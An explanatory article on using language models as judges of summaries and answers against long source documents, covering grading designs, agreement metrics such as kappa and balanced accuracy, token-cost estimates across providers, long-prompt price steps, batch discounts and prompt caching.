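# Using a language model to judge open-ended outputs against long source documents: cost and reliability

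## What the judge is asked to do, and how its verdicts are scored

In LLM-as-a-judge, one large language model grades text that another model has written. The grading model, called the judge, receives the text with instructions and returns a score, a preference or a yes/no verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists model comparison, reward signals for training and training data selection among the uses of LLM judges. The text under review is often based on one long document, such as a lease, a court file or a novel. To tell whether a summary of a court file is right, the judge has to read the file too. Reading it costs money on every request and can make the judge less accurate.

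### From matching strings to asking a model

When a question has one short answer, a program can grade outputs by comparing strings, but a summary has no single right wording. The metric ROUGE counts how many words or runs of words an output shares with a human-written reference summary. If the reference is "the tenant may not sublet the flat", the output "the tenant may sublet the flat" contains six of the seven words but means the opposite, while "renting it out to others is forbidden" is right and scores zero. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a milder example, in which a factually correct summary scores lower than another because it uses synonyms. Overlap does work when the answers are mostly names. On the text questions in *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, ROUGE and similar metrics ranked systems much as people did,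 with correlations above 0.85.

Using language models as graders became popular in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with about 3,000 expert votes. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. MT-Bench did not test grading against a long document.

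### One grading call

In the notation of You et al., the judge is a function, ŷ = J(x, C), that takes the text to be graded, x, and a context, C, and returns a verdict, ŷ. When the judge grades against a document, x is the output, which may be a summary, answer or report. The context contains the source, which is the document the output must respect, and a criterion, which is one question the judge must answer about the output. A list of criteria is a rubric. A call is one request to the judge, with its own prompt and verdict.

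*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the judge prompts for a benchmark in which models answer requests about a supplied document. One prompt gives the judge the user's request, the document and the response, with instructions to split the response into sentences and label each one supported, unsupported, contradictory or in no need of support (a greeting, for instance). The judge must also give a short rationale for every label and copy out the passage that supports or contradicts the sentence. In the prompt's example, the document contains only the facts that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is contradictory. "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and would be even if it were true, because the judge checks claims only against the document.

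A judge that never receives the source cannot apply such a criterion. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which someone asked the average cost of building a second floor onto a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not work out a figure from them. The judge found nothing wrong with this careful, modest answer in three separate runs when it saw only the reply. It flagged the answer at once when it was also given the passages, because one of them put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot.

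### Scores, comparisons, rankings and claims

A judge can grade outputs pointwise, pairwise or listwise. A pointwise judge gives a single output a number or a label. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. A pairwise judge picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. This is an easier question, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, which take 90 calls if the judge sees every pair in both orders to cancel out a preference for one position. A listwise judge ranks several outputs in one prompt, so it reads the source once for the whole set, but the prompt is longer and more crowded.

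A verdict can also cover anything from one claim, meaning a single checkable statement, to the whole output. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a practitioner's guide, splits a sentence about a tenant's breach of a lease into three claims (missed payments, lapsed insurance, an unauthorised sublet), gives each a yes/no check against the lease and reports the share that the lease supports. Jacovi and colleagues fail the whole response if any claim is unsupported. A report with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 95% by the guide's rule and fails by theirs, so two published "factuality scores" may not be comparable.

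In the coarsest form of the task, the judge gives an overall quality score, say from 1 to 10, that blends faithfulness to the source with relevance, completeness and style. This score does not show where an error lies, but it can reflect problems that a claim check misses. For example, if a tenant asks what happens after a missed payment, the answer "Clause 4.2 of the lease agreement addresses missed payments" is faithful to the source but useless. To stop models from scoring well with vague answers, Jacovi and colleagues added a separate check of whether the response addresses the request. A claim check also misses omissions, and *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) found that models summarising legal cases were more prone to leave out key information than to invent it. Finding an omission requires knowing what the whole source contains, whereas checking a claim may take only one passage.

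### What changes when the source is long

Models process text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average token at about three-quarters of an English word, so 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, including any reasoning it does before answering. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of one million tokens for every model in the company's October 2026 line-up, including the cheapest, so a source of 100,000 tokens fits easily.

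Some specialised judges still have much smaller windows. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested "decision models", which are built to choose among fixed options, on pairs of responses to contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Two of the models had 32,000-token windows and could not judge most of the longer items. Their overall accuracy was about 46%, mostly because of these rejected prompts. On the items they did answer, their accuracy was 70% and 74%.

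A model may use a source poorly even when the whole source fits in its context window. The evidence that settles a claim may be one sentence in 100,000 tokens. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of the decision model Jev on a set of long-document tasks fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. In a companion test, Jev and two ordinary language models all did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the text. Length can hurt performance even when the model finds the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded problems with irrelevant tokens, even blank space, and performance fell although the models could still reproduce the relevant evidence word for word. These were mostly question-answering and reasoning tests, and some of the models were older and smaller, so the results give reason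 to expect trouble in grading but don't measure how much.

People also find long sources hard. Dou and colleagues, whose legal cases often exceed 100,000 tokens, needed 160 hours of human annotation to check their evaluation method. Human labels, the verdicts people give for checking a judge, are therefore scarce for such material. They are probably also less reliable than on short texts, since a tired reader can miss the same sentence the model missed.

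A judge retains nothing between calls, so each call must include the source again. Checking 20 claims in separate calls against a 100,000-token source means processing two million tokens of input to grade a summary that might be only a page long.

Many studies test how well judges grade long outputs, which is a different problem from judging outputs against long source documents. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that the average output length in seven earlier judge benchmarks ranged from 94 to 446 tokens. Outputs in their own benchmark average about 9,250 tokens, but in its basic setting the judge sees no source document. The failures they found also differ from those that involve long sources. For example, one judge gave 9.26 to a 12,000-token answer that covered a lot of background but spent only a few sentences on the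 actual question, while the human score was 5.87. The source documents in FACTS Grounding average only 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. It is worth checking both the source and output lengths in a study before applying its results to a new task.

### Measuring agreement with people

Suppose a judge and a human each check the same 1,000 claims against a source, accepting the sound ones and rejecting the flawed ones.

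| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Judge rejects | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, here 860 of 1,000, or 86%. It is called raw agreement when neither side counts as the truth. A judge that accepted every claim without reading the source would score higher, at 90%.

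Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders accepted claims at the same overall rates but chose which ones at random. Here both graders accept 90% of claims and agree on 86%, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

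With the human labels taken as correct, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed claims the judge catches and the share of sound claims it passes. Here the judge catches 30 of the 100 flawed claims (30%) and passes 830 of the 900 sound ones (92.2%), so it scores 0.61. The judge that accepts every claim scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025, *Balanced Accuracy*) prefer balanced accuracy to kappa because it does not depend on how common flaws are. If the judge's two rates stay as in the example but only 10 of the 1,000 claims are flawed, balanced accuracy stays at 0.61, while kappa drops to about 0.05. They also show that a weak judge shrinks the measured difference between models. The true difference in flaw rates is multiplied by the sum of the judge's two rates minus one, which is 0.22 here. If one model gets 10% of its claims wrong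 and another 20%, this judge will report 10% and about 12%.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rate of missed flaws and the rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show that 70 of the judge's 100 rejections were false alarms. A person checking the flagged claims would notice that first. Balanced accuracy also assumes that the human labels are correct, which is optimistic when the sources are long.

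Some researchers drop kappa because it is sensitive to skewed labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, whose corrections for chance lower the score less when labels are skewed. These measures may suit that paper, which aims to show that human annotators agree with one another. On the 1,000 claims above, though, a judge that misses 70% of the flaws scores 0.72 on PABAK and 0.83 on AC1.

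Real judges can also be more accurate overall while missing more flawed responses. Jacovi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge with several prompts on a set of responses, 87% of which were sound. When asked for one verdict on the whole response, it was 85% accurate but passed 94% of the flawed responses. When asked to label each sentence, it was 81% accurate but passed only 32% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, did worse with the same sentence-by-sentence prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes the benchmark's successor, reports a similar contrast between models. The most accurate judge, at 80.9%, caught about 10 of 68 flawed responses, while GPT-5, at 71.6%, caught about 46.

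Published kappas should also be read carefully. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity* and report that raw agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance cannot explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. Their raw figure excludes items that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. They also distinguish agreement with people from repeatability, which is the judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same items again. A judge that always picked the first of two outputs would be perfectly repeatable, even if it often disagreed with people.

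For scores and rankings, the usual measure is rank correlation, which compares the order of the outputs and ignores the size of the scores. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. Kendall's is the number of pairs of outputs that the judge and human order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant, tau-b, accounts for ties. If the judge ranks five summaries as the human does but swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and Kendall's is 0.6, so the two are not interchangeable.

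A judge's agreement with people also depends on whether it is ranking whole systems or individual answers. In *CUS-QA*, a Llama 3.3 70B judge ranked whole systems almost exactly as people did, with correlations above 0.95 in most conditions. On individual answers, the correlations for judges of this type were around 0.6 to 0.8. Errors on single answers partly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of answers, so a judge good enough to choose between two summarisers may still be too unreliable to decide whether a particular summary can be released.

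## Estimating the bill before any savings

A judge's bill depends on how many calls it needs and how many tokens pass through each one. Providers charge one price for input tokens, meaning everything in the prompt, and a higher price for output tokens, meaning everything the model writes. The second term is confusing here, because the output under review is part of the judge's input. The judge's own output tokens are its verdict. A grading run costs

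cost = N × [p_in × (S + O + C) + p_out × V]

where N is the number of calls, S, O and C are the lengths in tokens of the source, the output and the criterion, V is the length of the verdict, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. C should include the fixed instructions, such as the definition of "unsupported" and any examples. The people who label items to check the judge are a separate expense.

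### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to grade 20 summaries, each 1,000 tokens long, of one 150,000-token source (about 112,000 words). There are 10 criteria of 500 tokens each, and each criterion gets its own call, so grading takes 20 × 10 = 200 calls. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Each call has 151,500 input tokens, which cost 60.6 cents, and a 300-token verdict, which costs 0.6 cents. The total is $122.40.

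| Part | Tokens over 200 calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 30,000,000 | $120.00 |
| Outputs under review | 200,000 | $0.80 |
| Criteria | 100,000 | $0.40 |
| Verdicts | 60,000 | $1.20 |
| Total | 30,360,000 | $122.40 |

The source accounts for 98% of the bill because the judge reads the same novel 200 times. Multiplying the number of calls by the source length and the input price gives $120, which is accurate enough for planning. This shortcut fails when the source is short. With a 2,500-token document, the average in FACTS Grounding, the same 200 calls would cost $4.40, and the source would account for less than half of that.

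Shortening each verdict from 300 tokens to a yes or no would save very little, at most $1.20, and would remove the rationale a person needs to check the judge's work.

Combining the criteria saves far more. If each call asks all ten questions about one output, there are only 20 calls, each with 156,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, and the total is $13.68. Some interfaces encourage this. OpenAI's Decisions API, which returns quick answers in a fixed format from the small model GPT-6 Luna, accepts up to 400 questions in one request, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The judge may grade less accurately when it answers ten questions at once, and the total doesn't account for that. Both totals also leave out prompt caching, which makes rereading the same text much cheaper.

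### What multiplies the calls

Other grading designs need many more calls. The figures below use the same source, judge and verdict length as the worked example.

| Design | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All ten criteria in one call per output | 20 | $14 |
| One call per output and criterion | 200 | $122 |
| The same, run three times | 600 | $367 |
| One call per claim, 30 claims per output | 600 | $365 |
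| Every pair of outputs in both orders, one overall criterion | 380 | $234 |
| Every pair in both orders, ten criteria in separate calls | 3,800 | $2,341 |

The claim figure assumes one claim of about 30 tokens for every 25 words of summary, and one question per claim. Splitting the summaries into claims takes another 20 calls, but these don't need to include the source and cost about 50 cents in total. Longer outputs contain more claims. At the same density, a 10,000-token report would yield about 300 claims and cost about $182 to check.

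Pairwise grading gets expensive fastest as the number of outputs grows. Doubling the outputs from 20 to 40 doubles the bill for pointwise grading but slightly more than quadruples it for pairwise grading, because the number of pairs rises from 190 to 780. A cheaper design compares each output with one fixed baseline, but gives up direct comparisons between outputs. For 20 outputs, grading each pair in both orders then takes 40 calls per criterion, or 400 calls and $246 for all ten criteria.

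With several judges, the formula applies to each one at its own prices. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10 per million tokens, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Argon at $4 and $20. Adding these two to Opus 5.5 would bring the 200-call example to $306, assuming all three models count tokens the same way. Running each judge three times would triple that to $918.

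The estimate also needs a small allowance for retries. Google Cloud doesn't charge for requests that return an error code, but a verdict in the wrong format is still a successful request, so the team pays for both that verdict and its replacement. If 5% of the 200 calls needed a second attempt, that would add about $6.

### Prices that rise with prompt length

The formula uses a fixed price per token, but for some models the price is higher once the prompt passes a certain length. The higher price then applies to the whole request, not just the tokens above the threshold.

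GPT-6 Astra's threshold is 272,000 input tokens. Above it, input costs twice as much and output one and a half times as much, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Above 200,000 tokens, Google Cloud raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price from $2 to $4 per million tokens and its output price from $12 to $18. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, has the lowest threshold and the largest increase of the three. Above 100,000 tokens, its input and output prices are five times as high, with input rising from $0.10 to $0.50.

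Anthropic's larger models have no price step for long prompts. The company removed its long-context surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*). For the larger models released since then, it also charges the same rate per token for 900,000 tokens as for 9,000. Google's Gemini 4 models have no step either. Google Cloud lists one set of prices for each model, and *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide from the software vendor Puter, states that the price of Argon holds "at any prompt length".

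It is less clear whether the step applies to GPT-6.2, released on November 17, 2026. In October, OpenAI's *Flagship models* had separate columns for short and long prompts. The late November version has a single set of prices, which could mean that OpenAI dropped the step or only that it simplified the table. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, reports that Astra still has the step at 272,000 tokens with the same multipliers. It is safer to budget for the step until a test settles the question. A single 280,000-token prompt to GPT-6.2 Sol can do so, because its input costs 56 cents without the step and $1.12 with it.

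Here is the 200-call example at standard prices, first with the original source and then with one twice as long, assuming that every model counts the same number of tokens for the same text.

| Judge | 150,000-token source | 300,000-token source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $122 | $242 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $122 | $242 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $61 | $242 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $61 | $242 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $61 | $242 with a step, $121 without |
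| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $15 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $3 | $12 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol cost half as much as Opus 5.5 with the shorter source and the same as Opus with the longer one. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same prices for short prompts, but 150,000 tokens is above Haiku's threshold for long-prompt pricing and well below Luna's, so Haiku costs five times as much as Luna for this job.

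A step can also change the best way to group the criteria. Suppose the judge is Haiku 5.5 and the source is 96,000 tokens long, with outputs and criteria as before. With one criterion per call, each prompt is 97,500 tokens and the 200 calls cost $1.98. With ten per call, each prompt is 102,000 tokens, which is past the threshold, and the 20 calls cost $1.17. With five per call, each prompt stays at 99,500 tokens and the 40 calls cost $0.43, even though the judge reads the source twice as often as with ten. The difference is small here, but a team that grades tens of thousands of outputs would notice it.

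The steps have some basis in the computation. When a model reads a prompt, each token passes through the model's weights once, and this work grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The model also relates each token to all the tokens before it, in an operation called attention. A prompt of n tokens has about n²/2 such pairs, so doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs. In a standard design with layers of width d, attention takes roughly n/(12d) times as much computation as the rest. At GPT-3's width (12,288), the two parts would be equal at about 147,000 tokens, and a prompt of that length would take twice as much computation per token as a very short one.

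This calculation can't predict a price, because companies rarely publish the designs of their current commercial models and many models use forms of attention that need less computation. Most list prices grow in proportion to length, and where prices rise in steps instead, the steps only roughly match the calculated curve.

### Reasoning tokens

Many models reason at length before they answer, and providers bill this reasoning as output even when they hide it from the user. Google's output price for developers, for example, includes "thinking tokens". V in the formula therefore has to cover both the verdict and the reasoning, which can be much longer than the verdict.

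For Opus 5.5, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so 30,000 tokens of reasoning cost as much as reading the 150,000-token source. Using 2,000 reasoning tokens per criterion adds $8 to the worked example, which hardly matters when the bill is $122. If all ten criteria share a call, the same amount of reasoning raises the bill from about $14 to about $22. Reasoning becomes a larger share of the cost when the judge rereads the source less often.

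The effort setting changes how much a model reasons but usually not the price per token, which OpenAI confirms for most of the work it bills through its coding tool Codex. The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that one drawing by GPT-6.2 Astra cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at the next setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum. The prompt is short, so the last figure corresponds to about 22,000 output tokens. A drawing by the older GPT-6 Astra cost less at maximum effort, 63.21 cents, despite that model's higher price per token.

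These are single drawings, and a judge answering a yes/no question may need far less reasoning. Still, 22,000 reasoning tokens per call would add $176 to the $245 cost of the 200-call example on GPT-6.2 Astra. Users can't always turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra has no zero-effort setting, and TrustList reports that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for zero effort.

Users may also pay for very long reasoning that produces no verdict. Gemini 4 models can write up to a million tokens in one response. Since November 13, 2026, Google Cloud has charged for responses longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request then times out. A cap on output length limits this cost, but one set too low can cut the judge off before it reaches a verdict.

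### Counting the tokens

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, differs between providers and sometimes between one provider's models. The same document can therefore have a different token count for each model, so the model with the lowest price per token may not produce the lowest bill.

Anthropic gives an indirect example of the size of the effect. The definition of its text-editor tool, a block of text that developers add to the prompt, takes up 745 tokens on Claude 4.6 and earlier models and 974 on Claude 4.7 and later ones, an increase of 31%. The count for a second tool rises by 33%, from 244 to 325. The likely reason is a new tokenizer. If a whole document grew by 31%, the source in the worked example would go from 150,000 tokens to about 196,000, and the bill would rise from $122 to about $160 at the same price per token. Tool definitions are short and look more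 like code than prose, so the change for ordinary prose could be smaller or larger.

Differences between tokenizers can also move a prompt past a length at which the price changes. A contract that is 80,000 tokens under one tokenizer would be about 105,000 under another that produces 31% more, which is past the threshold for Haiku 5.5.

File size is good enough for a first estimate of the token count. Anthropic estimates that a 10-kilobyte web page is about 2,500 tokens, or four bytes per token, so 600 kilobytes of plain English text is roughly 150,000 tokens. The size of a PDF is a poor guide because images and fonts can make up much of the file. Anthropic also offers a service that counts the tokens in a request before the developer sends it.

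A token count made in advance can't include the judge's reasoning. The easiest way to measure the reasoning is to run a few calls and read the usage figures returned with each response. Five calls from the worked example cost about $3. The trial calls should cover both easy and hard criteria, because the judge may reason much longer about some than others.

### Batch discounts and other adjustments

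Few grading runs are urgent, so most can use batch processing, in which a developer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half price for batch input and output. This cuts the 200-call example on Opus 5.5 from $122.40 to $61.20, and the version with all ten criteria in one call from $13.68 to $6.84. Price steps still apply, so Haiku 5.5 in a batch costs $0.05 per million input tokens up to 100,000 tokens and $0.25 above that.

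OpenAI also offers two prices between standard and batch for GPT-6.2. Requests that can wait up to two hours cost 30% less than the standard price, and those that can wait up to eight hours cost 40% less. On GPT-6.2 Sol, the example would cost $61 at the standard price, $43 within two hours, $37 within eight hours and $31 as a batch.

Batch processing doesn't suit every design. A judge that decides whether a user may see an answer has to reply immediately. Grading in stages is slow with batches, because the team has to wait for one batch to split the outputs into claims before it can submit a second to check them.

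Some options raise the bill. If a court file or medical record has to stay in a particular region, all three companies charge 10% more for the current models that offer this option. That would bring the worked example to $134.64. Fast mode, which returns answers sooner, doubles the price of Opus 5.5, and Anthropic doesn't combine it with the batch discount.

An estimate also needs a date, because prices change. A promotion halved the price of Gemini 4 Argon until November 30, 2026, so a team that budgeted $61 for the example in November would pay $122 in December. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027. Over longer periods, new models have often been cheaper than the ones they replaced. The same 200 calls would cost $459 with the older Opus 4.1, which Anthropic still lists at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens.

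## How prompt caching works and what it saves

In the 200-call example, $120 of the $122.40 pays for processing the same 150,000-token source repeatedly. Prompt caching removes most of that repetition. The provider stores what the model computed for the start of a prompt, called the prefix, and reuses it in later calls that start with the same prefix. Storing a prefix is called a cache write, and reusing it is called a cache read. A write usually costs somewhat more than ordinary input and a read far less.

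### What the model computes when it reads

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. To carry out attention, each layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token up to and including i, and takes a weighted average of their values:

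oᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The layer combines the result with the token's own vector, processes it further and passes it to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with its own matrices.

Suppose the source is a lease and a summary includes the claim that the tenant may sublet. When the model processes the word "sublet" in the summary, the query for that word can match keys from the lease's subletting clause, and the clause's values then change the word's vector. This requires the clause's keys and values at every layer, but the model no longer needs the clause's queries and doesn't have to run the clause through the layers again. The cache that OpenAI describes therefore holds only the key and value states, not the text.

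These states take up far more room than the text. A model of GPT-3's size, with 96 layers of width 12,288, produces 2 × 96 × 12,288 numbers per token, or about 2.4 million. At two bytes per number, the states for a 150,000-token source would fill about 700 gigabytes, while the plain text takes up about 600 kilobytes. Newer designs need much less because parts of a layer share keys and values, but the size still helps explain why providers delete the states after minutes or hours, and why Google charges for the time it stores some of them.

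### Why the prefix has to be identical

A token's states depend only on that token and the tokens before it. The states for the lease are therefore the same whichever summary or criterion follows, so all 200 calls can reuse one stored copy.

A change near the beginning, by contrast, alters the states for every later token. From the second layer on, the model computes each key and value from a vector that already contains information from earlier tokens. If someone corrects a typo on the first page of the lease, the states for everything after it change, even though the later words are the same. Likewise, a lease that comes after summary A in the prompt has different states from the same lease after summary B.

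OpenAI requires the whole prefix to match, including tool definitions and its own hidden instructions, which come before anything the developer writes. The model has to process everything after the first difference as new text.

### What each call still has to process

In the worked example, the summary and criterion at the end of each call add up to 1,500 tokens. At every layer, the model still has to compare these tokens with all 150,000 stored keys. That makes about 0.23 billion token pairs per layer, compared with about 11.5 billion for reading the whole prompt from scratch, so roughly 2% of the attention work remains. The rest of the computation grows in proportion to the number of new tokens, so about 1% of it remains.

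The judge also has to write its verdict, which it does one token at a time. Each token needs its own pass through the model's layers, and providers charge the full output price for it.

Prompt caching reuses the states the model computed for text it has already processed. The model still generates a new response each time, and OpenAI states that identical requests may get different ones. A team can therefore still run the judge three times on the same summary to see whether it agrees with itself. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, a comparison of providers' prices, describes a cache hit as returning a stored response, but that would be a different technique. Caching shouldn't make the judge less accurate, because the reused states are the same ones the model would otherwise recompute. By contrast, combining criteria in one call, or showing the judge only part of the source, changes what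 the judge reads and could change its verdicts.

Caching also saves time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024) reports a test with a 100,000-token book in which the model began its answer after 2.4 seconds instead of 11.5. However, OpenAI counts cached tokens in full towards a customer's tokens-per-minute limit, so the 200 calls would still count as about 30 million tokens. With a limit of one million per minute, the run would take about half an hour.

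### The cost of calls that share a source

Take the price of one ordinary reading of the source as the unit. Let w be the price of a cache write and r the price of a cache read, both as multiples of that unit. The first of n calls writes the source to the cache and the other n − 1 read it, so together they cost

w + (n − 1)r

instead of n. Caching is cheaper when w + (n − 1)r < n, which rearranges to

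n > (w − r) / (1 − r)

With w = 1.25 and r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.15 / 0.9, or about 1.28, so caching pays off from the second call. Two calls cost as much as 1.35 ordinary readings instead of 2. With w = 2 and the same r, the right-hand side is 1.9 / 0.9, or about 2.11, so caching pays off from the third call, when the total is 2.2 readings instead of 3. Two calls cannot save money at w = 2, whatever the read price, because the write alone costs as much as two ordinary readings.

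In OpenAI's example, ten calls cost 2.15 readings instead of 10 when w = 1.25 and r = 0.1. The table gives the costs for other prices and numbers of calls.

| Calls | No caching | w = 1.25, r = 0.1 | w = 1.25, r = 0.05 | w = 2, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.45 | 1.35 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.15 | 1.70 | 2.90 |
| 200 | 200 | 21.15 | 11.20 | 21.90 |

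The write price matters most when there are few calls. At 200 calls, raising the write price from 1.25 to 2 adds less than 4% to the cost of the source, while halving the read price nearly halves that cost. A team with many calls per source can therefore pay more for the write if that makes the cache last longer.

### What providers charge

In 2024, Anthropic launched prompt caching with writes at 1.25 times the normal input price and reads at 0.1 times. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024) introduced half-price reads with no extra charge for writes. Reads have since become cheaper on many models, and OpenAI has added a charge for writes.

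Google Cloud's *Context cache overview* describes two kinds of caching, implicit and explicit. Implicit caching is automatic and has no storage fee, but it doesn't guarantee a cache hit. With explicit caching, the developer creates a named cache, gets a guaranteed discount and pays for storage by the hour. Among companies that publish their models' weights, DeepSeek has some of the cheapest cache reads. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives an off-peak input price of 1 yuan per million tokens, or 0.02 yuan for cached tokens.

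All the prices below are multiples of the ordinary input price.

| Provider | Write | Read | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.25 or 2 | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 on Fable 5.2 | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | 1.25 or 2.5 | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| Google, implicit | 1 | 0.1 on Gemini 3, 0.05 on Gemini 4 | Up to 24 hours, usually less |
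| Google, explicit | 1, plus hourly storage | 0.1 on Gemini 3 | 60 minutes unless changed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 0.02 | No fixed period |

In the Anthropic and OpenAI rows, the higher write price is for the longer lifetime. These are total prices, so a write at 1.25 replaces the ordinary charge for those tokens.

OpenAI's price for reading cached tokens on its newest models is uncertain. Its caching guide gives the rate of 0.05 times the ordinary input price only for the two GPT-6.1 models, but Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same ratio, with cached tokens at $0.40 per million and ordinary input at $8. In the 200-call example, Astra would cost about $18 at that rate and $30 at 0.1. Each response's usage figures show how many tokens came from the cache, so comparing them with the bill for a small trial run would show the actual price.

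From January 12, 2027, Google Cloud will charge 1.25 for cache writes on Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Its price table has no write charge for Gemini 4 Argon.

Storage fees change the break-even point for explicit caches. For Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, Google lists ordinary input at $2 per million tokens, cached input at $0.20 and storage at $4.50 per million tokens per hour. A 150,000-token source costs 30 cents to read normally, 3 cents to read from the cache and 67.5 cents an hour to store. Each cache read saves 27 cents, so two and a half reads an hour cover the storage. If all the calls fall within one hour, the explicit cache pays off from the fourth call. Forgetting to delete the cache would cost $16.20 a day.

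DeepSeek doesn't charge extra for cache writes, so caching saves money from the second call. Its prices for cached and ordinary input both double at peak times, so the ratio of cached to ordinary price stays at 0.02. The discount was slightly smaller on the models it sold just before V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Flash at $0.007 per million cached input tokens and $0.22 per million uncached ones, a ratio of about 0.03.

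When several companies host the same open-weight model, the cache discount depends on the host, so the low ratios in the table don't apply to every provider. Artificial Analysis lists V4.1 Flash on Scaleway, a European cloud provider, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $0.14 for cached ones, a ratio of 0.2, which is ten times DeepSeek's own. On Crusoe, another host, Qwen3.8 27B costs $0.25 uncached and $0.15 cached, so caching saves at most 40% of the input cost.

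Teams with confidential sources may also want to know how providers handle the cached states. OpenAI may store them encrypted for up to 24 hours and does not share them between organisations. Google Cloud keeps each project's cache separate and lets customers turn off implicit caching.

### The 200-call example with caching

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to write to the five-minute cache and $0.20 per million to read from it. The table repeats the worked example with one criterion per call and with all ten criteria in each call. Its figures apply when the first call writes the source to the cache and every later call reads it from there, which depends on how the team arranges the calls.

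| Part | 200 calls, no caching | 200 calls, cached | 20 calls, no caching | 20 calls, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading of the source | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.60 | $0.75 |
| Later readings | $119.40 | $5.97 | $11.40 | $0.57 |
| Summaries and criteria | $1.20 | $1.20 | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| Verdicts | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Total | $122.40 | $9.12 | $13.68 | $3.00 |

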